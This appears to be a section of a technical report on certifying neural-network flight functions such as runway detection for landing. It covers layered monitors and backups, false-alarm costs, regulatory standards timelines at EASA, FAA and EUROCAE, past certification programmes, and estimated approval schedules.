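Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A reactor has a normal control system, a second system that keeps the reactor within limits, and a shutdown system that engineers verify to the highest standard. In an aircraft, a second AI system with its own camera could catch many of the runway network's errors early. Its purpose would be to make interventions by the conventional guard rare, so it would not need strong proof. The safety argument would still depend on the conventional guard.

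### What the monitor costs

The best conventional monitor for the runway network would probably use the airport's radio beam. But if the beam is accurate enough to check the network, the autopilot could usually follow the beam instead of using the network. Unless engineers found another check, the coverage rule in F3269 would also prohibit the network at airports without a beam, where the network would help most.

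This problem has two partial solutions. A monitor that only has to detect an error of thirty metres can use a less accurate sensor than an autopilot that has to steer within five metres. The network could also be useful as a cross-check when someone interferes with satellite navigation. In both cases, the network is less useful than it would be if engineers could trust it on its own.

Some functions have no simple safe fallback. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area. This can be acceptable over empty land, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A go-around only postpones the landing, so if the aircraft is short of fuel and every nearby airport is in fog, the backup needs another way to land. One example in the ASTM standard uses the pilot as a second backup, which works only if the pilot can see the problem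 and has time to act.

False alarms also cost safety. Suppose that the runway network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours of use. With three-minute approaches, that is one error in 200,000 approaches. If the monitor raises a false alarm on one approach in 1,000, there are 200 false alarms for every real one, and crews may stop believing them. If one forced go-around in a million ended in a crash, the false alarms alone would add a risk of:

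10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per approach

This is half the limit of one catastrophic error in 500 million landings. Brat and Pai accept that a more critical monitor may need a higher rate of false alarms, but few extra false alarms are acceptable during a landing.

Bansal and colleagues found that cautious monitors can greatly reduce a vehicle's performance even when the AI has no fault. In their design, when a command is unsafe, the monitor sends its limits to the learned software and requests a new one. It uses the backup only if the second command is also unsafe. They also let the monitor use some of the AI's outputs, which designers normally forbid, and derive the conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. On an approach, the extra attempt might avoid some unnecessary go-arounds, but it would take time. If the attempt added half a second to the two-second delay in the earlier example,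 the monitor would have to hand over at 23 metres instead of 19.

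## How many years the whole demonstration would take

Nobody has yet taken a learned flight-control function through all the work described so far, so any estimate of how long that would take is a forecast. It must include time to write standards that authorities accept, invent methods for objectives that nobody can yet meet, and take one product through approval. Some of this work can overlap, so adding up the separate durations would overestimate the total.

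### Forecasts so far

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) is the nearest thing to an official estimate. It puts the first approvals of Level 1 systems, which assist a person, in 2025. It puts the first Level 2 and Level 3A approvals, with single-pilot airliners as one example, in about 2035, and full autonomy after 2050. EASA calls the 2035 date "not a formal target" and says it reflects the expectations of the major aviation companies. The date is therefore a guess about when products will arrive and isn't based on the work that verification requires.

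EASA gives technical reasons for expecting a long wait. It wrote in 2023 that available technology did not manage uncertainty well enough for autonomous flight. It also doubted that machine learning alone could always provide enough assurance for automatic decisions at Level 2 and above, and noted that some companies were therefore combining machine learning with other kinds of AI.

The FAA has published no comparable dates. Its AI roadmap does not predict how fast aviation will adopt AI, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* concludes that safety-critical uses require "significant advancements" in assurance and certification, but does not estimate how many years those would take.

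Short-range forecasts have tended to be too optimistic. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, said that the agency's framework made a first Level 1 certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In October 2025 AOPA knew of no certified safety-critical AI. Daedalean's old roadmap scheduled a landing aid for 2023 and emergency landings for 2024. These forecasts were for easier functions, so the dates for harder ones deserve at least as much doubt.

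### Writing the standards

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee began work in 2019. EUROCAE wanted the committee's first report, the statement of concerns, within six months, but it took at least a year. By December 2023 the committee had held 24 plenary meetings and reached draft 5B of its machine-learning standard, ED-324. SAE Update (2024) reports that much of the work before the latest of those meetings had gone into resolving conflicting views.

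The publication date has since moved twice. In mid-2025 EUROCAE listed it as 31 December 2025. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026, with a second SAE ballot in March. The current target is 31 December 2026. A collection of worked use cases has also been delayed, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

If ED-324 appears on time, its first issue will have taken more than seven years. The industry took about as long, from 2005 to 2011, to revise DO-178B into DO-178C, even though it was starting from a working standard. The first issue of ED-324 also covers only levels up to DAL C. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which is planned for a later issue, and the committee does not expect to finish even the gap analysis for it until June 2027.

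EASA's rulemaking has moved faster. The agency set the task in June 2024 and published its first proposal 17 months later. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final text of the general specifications for 2027, together with guidance on how to meet them. The same plan records how long EASA took over a simpler change, which was to let airliners use ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant for them:

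| Stage | ACAS Xa | AI trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| EASA sets the task | December 2019 | June 2024 |
| First proposal | May 2023 | November 2025 |
| EASA's formal opinion | June 2024 | None needed for the general specifications |
| European regulation | March 2025 | None needed for the general specifications |
| Final EASA text | Planned for early 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

The ACAS Xa rule took more than five years, although the equipment already had an industry standard. EASA saved time on AI by dropping a planned set of new binding rules, called Part-AI, in favour of a detailed specification, which does not have to pass through the European Commission. EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025) describes the specification as "soft law".

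EASA still has to connect the general text to the rules for each part of aviation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that it may have to amend. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would begin this work in 2026. In September Ryan described it as still to come. EASA plans to finish the work on airworthiness, drones and air traffic management in 2027, and on areas such as airports in 2028. These dates may change soon, because the agency expects to publish a fully revised plan towards the end of 2026.

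At the November 2025 meeting recorded in those minutes, Cyprus worried that AI was changing so fast that the rules might be out of date by 2027. EASA replied that it was trying to speed up and that special conditions covered current technology in the meantime. That answer is reasonable for individual projects, since EASA published its first special condition on machine learning in April 2022, years before any general rule. An authority can write a condition quickly once it knows what evidence to ask for. The FAA estimated 170 staff hours for a cybersecurity special condition, or about a month of one person's work.

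Spain raised a different problem, the need to train inspectors. EASA replied that it was concentrating on aircraft design for now, so national authorities did not yet need new staff. But it had acknowledged in its roadmap that its own experts did not develop AI and risked knowing less than the applicants they assessed. An authority with few specialists can handle only a few projects at once, so later applicants may have to wait.

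No regulator has published a date for accepting learned components at DAL A. EASA expects to finish its policy on Level 3 systems in 2028, but that policy concerns how much authority the software has, which is separate from the limit on assurance levels.

### Inventing the missing methods

Research is harder to schedule than committee work because nobody knows which problems have solutions. EASA's main attempt to fill the gaps was the MLEAP project, in which Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years seeking ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the project's final report. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues found that developers still had to choose between complete proofs for small networks and incomplete evidence for large ones.

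Publication also takes time. The FAA's research report appeared 21 months after the work it covers ended. Neural-network verification changed a good deal in that time, so an authority that relies on such reports may have an outdated view of what is possible.

Work on verifying the ACAS Xu networks provides one measured rate of progress. It took nine years to get from Reluplex, which left some of the standard queries unfinished, to programs that settle them all within minutes. Those networks have only five inputs, and engineers could write down the properties exactly. For the runway network, researchers also have to find a way to describe every image that counts as a runway in rain, and that problem has no similar record of progress to extrapolate from.

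An application's methods can still be years from ready after early experiments with it. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reports that EASA and Daedalean had completed a joint project on learned visual landing guidance by the time EASA issued its first guidance on machine learning in 2021. Five years later, EASA's guidance still ruled out such a system wherever its errors could cause a crash.

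### How long comparable systems took

Past programmes help with the time needed for a single product, provided that the starting dates are clear:

| System | Start | Approval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, with digital fly-by-wire | Programme launch, March 1984 | Certification, February 1988 | 4 years |
| Correction of the 737 MAX software | First crash, October 2018 | FAA lifts the grounding, November 2020 | 2 years |
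| Garmin emergency autoland | Public announcement, October 2019 | First aircraft type, May 2020 | 7 months, excluding earlier development |
| ACAS X | FAA-funded research, about 2008 | Industry standard, 2018; European rule for ACAS Xa, March 2025 | 10 and 17 years |
| Daedalean traffic detection | Application, December 2021 | Two of four audits complete, June 2025 | More than 3.5 years |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. NASA first flew a fighter with digital fly-by-wire in May 1972, nearly 16 years before the Airbus A320 was certified. The first edition of DO-178, the guidance for certifying airborne software, appeared in 1982. Airbus then took only four years to get the A320 from launch to certification. It kept mechanical links to the rudder and the horizontal tail as a backup, so the first passengers did not depend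 on the computers alone.

The 737 MAX correction shows how long a modest software change can take when an authority no longer trusts the original analysis. Boeing knew that MCAS, a conventional software function, had failed, and it lost money every day the fleet couldn't fly. The FAA still took 20 months from the grounding to let the aircraft fly again, because officials re-examined much more than MCAS. An ordinary update should take far less time. Correcting a runway network that had caused an accident could easily take longer, because engineers might be unable to find the fault in its weights.

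Garmin's dates, by contrast, understate the time needed. The seven months cover only the publicly visible end of a long development, and the approval was for one type of aircraft. The European and American approvals for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO came six years later. A developer of learned landing software would similarly have to show that the software works with each aircraft's camera position, autopilot and handling.

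Daedalean's project is the closest comparison, because it uses a neural network and a camera and aims for DAL C. Part of its three and a half years with the authorities probably went into working out the process itself. The next applicant should benefit from that work, but it is impossible to tell how much from a single project.

### Learned agents in a fighter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme on AI for air combat in 2019. In August 2020, AI agents built by companies and trained largely by reinforcement learning fought one another in a simulator. In December 2022, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. In September 2023, they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA counted 21 test flights over that period and more than 100,000 lines of changes to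 flight-critical software.

The programme took about four years to reach some of the most demanding flying there is, while Daedalean spent nearly as long on the first half of its audits. Most of the difference comes from what each group had to show. The Air Force had to show that a particular set of flights was safe enough to attempt over a test range, with trained crew and with safety pilots in the cockpit who could switch the agents off. It did not have to show that the agents would be safe with passengers on board, in any weather, on thousands of aircraft.

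The flights also provide very little statistical evidence. If each lasted two hours, the total would be 42 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, the formula for failure-free testing would only put the failure rate below one every 14 hours. The real evidence is weaker because the software kept changing, and hours flown with one version do not count fully towards the next.

The programme shows that verifying the AI takes more of the time than developing its ability to fly. It also shows how much faster a team can work when something other than the AI keeps the aircraft safe. The safety pilots did the job that a monitor and backup would have to do on an airliner, and they could use judgement that no simple monitor has.

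### A schedule for a monitored aid

Suppose a company starts in January 2027 and wants its DAL C runway network only to outline the runway on a display in good weather. The pilots fly the approach themselves, and a conventional monitor removes the outline if it disagrees with the aircraft's other navigation equipment. All the durations below are estimates, and only the last can be compared with a recent project.

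| Step | Years | Runs in parallel with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the hazards, operating conditions and plan with the authority | 0.5 to 1 | None |
| 2. Collect and label images | 1 to 2 | Step 4 |
| 3. Train, convert and verify the network | 0.5 to 1 | Step 4 |
| 4. Develop the display software and the monitor | 1.5 to 2.5 | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5. Attack the finished network | 0.5 to 1 | Step 6 |
| 6. Test the system in the aircraft | 0.5 to 1 | Step 5 |
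| 7. Complete the audits and obtain approval | 0.5 to 1.5 | None |

Done one after another, these steps would take 5 to 10 years. The total falls when different teams work at the same time, because only the longest chain counts, which here is steps 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7:

- shortest: 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 years
- longest: 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 6.5 years

The company would finish between early 2030 and mid-2033. Daedalean's experience suggests that the second half of that range is more likely, at least for a company doing this for the first time.

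The machine-learning standards should not delay this project. Step 3 begins in the middle of 2028 at the earliest, and ED-324 and EASA's specifications should exist by then even if both slip by another year. If they don't, the company can ask for a special condition. Collecting images will probably determine the schedule, because the company has to photograph runways in every season its operating conditions include. If reviewers find in April that the data lacks snow, the company may have to wait until December to photograph it.

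Standards for attacks on machine learning could delay the project. EUROCAE plans to publish a report on them at the end of 2026, but the FAA has said it needs a full standard. If the committee then spent three and a half years on one, the time planned for the revision of DO-356A, it would finish in mid-2030. The fastest version of this project would be complete by then, so the company would have to agree its attack tests with the authority separately and accept the risk of repeating some of them.

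### A schedule for an unmonitored landing function

Now suppose the autopilot follows the learned system down to touchdown in fog, with no conventional monitor between them. A wrong position estimate could destroy the aircraft, so the function needs DAL A. The rule against single failures also requires at least two cameras and two separate networks, and evidence that no single cause will mislead both networks.

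| Step | Years | What can overlap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invent adequate methods for specifying, proving and measuring perception at DAL A | 5 to 15 | Image collection, and landings where the network runs without steering | A guess, with no close precedent |
| 2. Turn the methods into standards that authorities accept | 3 to 7 more | Early drafts can start during step 1 | Estimate from ED-324 and the revision of DO-356A |
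| 3. Develop the aircraft system | 4 to 7 | Most or all of it can overlap with steps 1 and 2 | Estimate from the A320 |
| 4. Verify the final system against the standards, fly it and obtain approval | 2 to 4 more | Little | Estimate |

If step 3 adds nothing to the total, the other three give:

- shortest: 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 years
- longest: 15 + 7 + 4 = 26 years

Counting from January 2027, approval would come between 2037 and 2053. This range overlaps the later period in EASA's roadmap, about 2035 to beyond 2050, but the overlap is weak support for either estimate because both depend on guesses about research. Approval could also come after 2053, or not at all, because step 1 would never end if nobody found a way to specify what a runway looks like, or to show that two networks will not fail together.

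The table has no row for demonstrating the failure rate by flying because a thousand aircraft would need about a thousand years to do it. The methods in step 1 would have to make most of that flying unnecessary. Running the network during real landings without letting it steer would still expose common faults early, and the company could start doing this years before any standard was ready.

### What could make it shorter

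AI can now write long mathematical proofs that a small program checks line by line, and this could reduce the labor of formal verification. In the 2000s, Australian researchers spent about 20 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel with some 8,700 lines of C code. A conventional monitor for the runway network might be of similar size. If an AI could write the monitor's proof in weeks, a company could prove properties that it would once have only tested.

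An authority would not need to trust the AI that writes the proof, because an incorrect proof fails the check. Engineers would still have to trust the checker, the mathematical model of the software and the statement to be proved. This fits a principle that EASA set out for Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026. Under that principle, an AI tool may not need qualification if the organisation using it verifies its output fully and independently.

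How much time the AI saves depends on which work it speeds up. If proof and other analysis take up half of step 3 in the display aid's schedule, or three to six months, eliminating that time would shorten the whole project by about 8 per cent. Proving the monitor in a week would not bring approval forward, because the company would still be collecting images. It might make the monitor safer, which is a better reason to do it than saving time.

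The landing function could gain much more from AI, because research is the largest part of its schedule. If AI halved the time needed to invent the methods, the total would fall from 10–26 years to 7.5–18.5. If AI produced all the methods in one year, standards and approval would still take 5 to 11 years, for a total of 6 to 12. Committees and authorities would have to work differently to shorten those 5 to 11 years. AI could sort the 1,800 comments that ED-324 received in its first SAE ballot and draft answers to them, but committee members would still have to agree on the answers.

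AI may also reduce the paperwork. Ryan reported that one finalist at EASA's September conference was Xcert AI, a tool that helps engineers work through certification requirements. EASA's roadmap lists checking applicants' documents as a possible use of AI in a public authority. Less paperwork would help with the final audits and perhaps ease the shortage of specialists.

Simulation is a more established way to save time. EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* explains how an applicant can use a simulator to help show that a vertical-takeoff aircraft meets handling requirements. The German Aerospace Center also expects virtual assessments to replace some tests and help technology mature sooner, according to Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner*. Engineers can measure and model the forces that determine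 handling, but it is much harder to simulate faithfully how a wet runway looks through a dirty lens. A company could therefore probably use a simulator to cut flight tests of how its autopilot responds to a position error, but would save less time on testing how the network interprets images of the runway.

A monitored design saves more time than either, because it changes what the company has to prove. For example, a network at DAL C could steer the autopilot while a conventional monitor at DAL A checks the path against the airport's radio beam. The company could start from the schedule for the display aid, then add perhaps half a year to a year to persuade the authority that the monitor is adequate protection, and one or two years of landings in which the network does not steer. The total would be about 5 to 10 years, and the company would not need to wait for a new theory of perception.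 But this design would work only at airports with a suitable beam. Elsewhere, the company would first have to find another independent check, which could put it back on the research schedule.

### What could make it longer

Both schedules end at the first approval, but a neural network will probably need retraining after that. Suppose the landing aid is in service and the company wants to add images from 20 new airports. The old test results would not apply to the retrained network. If the company has automated its tests and proofs, it might repeat them in a week. A new attack campaign could take three months, in parallel with two months of tests in the aircraft. The authority might then need three to six months to review the change. On these estimates, each new version would reach airlines 6 to 9 months after training.

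A company that did this every year for 30 years would spend 15 to 22 years on re-approvals, several times as long as the original project. Few companies would accept that. Most would probably leave the network unchanged for years and group improvements into occasional updates, as they do with other aircraft software, so known weaknesses would stay in service longer.

The work needed after each retraining depends heavily on the reason for trusting the system. If the safety case rests on the network, as it would for the unmonitored landing function, the company must revisit the most difficult part of the evidence each time. If it rests on an unchanged monitor, the company may only have to show that the new network doesn't disturb the monitor or trigger it too often. ASTM's working group and NASA's researchers disagree about whether that is enough, and the authorities' decision could affect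 the total work over the system's lifetime more than any improvement in proof technology.

New attacks add work that the company cannot schedule. In the slower version of the display aid's timetable, the attack tests finish as much as a year and a half before approval, and the aircraft may then fly for decades. If, during the final audits, researchers publish a stronger method of designing printed patterns, the authority could reasonably ask for another campaign of attack tests. If an attack succeeded, the company would have to retrain the AI, which means repeating steps 3, 5, 6 and 7. Allowing for the overlap between steps 5 and 6, that would add 1.5 to 3.5 years.

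The AI tools that help engineers write proofs can also help attackers search for patterns and software flaws to exploit. A proof would still hold against any attack that its statement covers. Faster tools on both sides would mean more frequent testing for attacks it doesn't cover, such as a new kind of light shone into the camera, and an authority might reasonably give each approval an expiry date.
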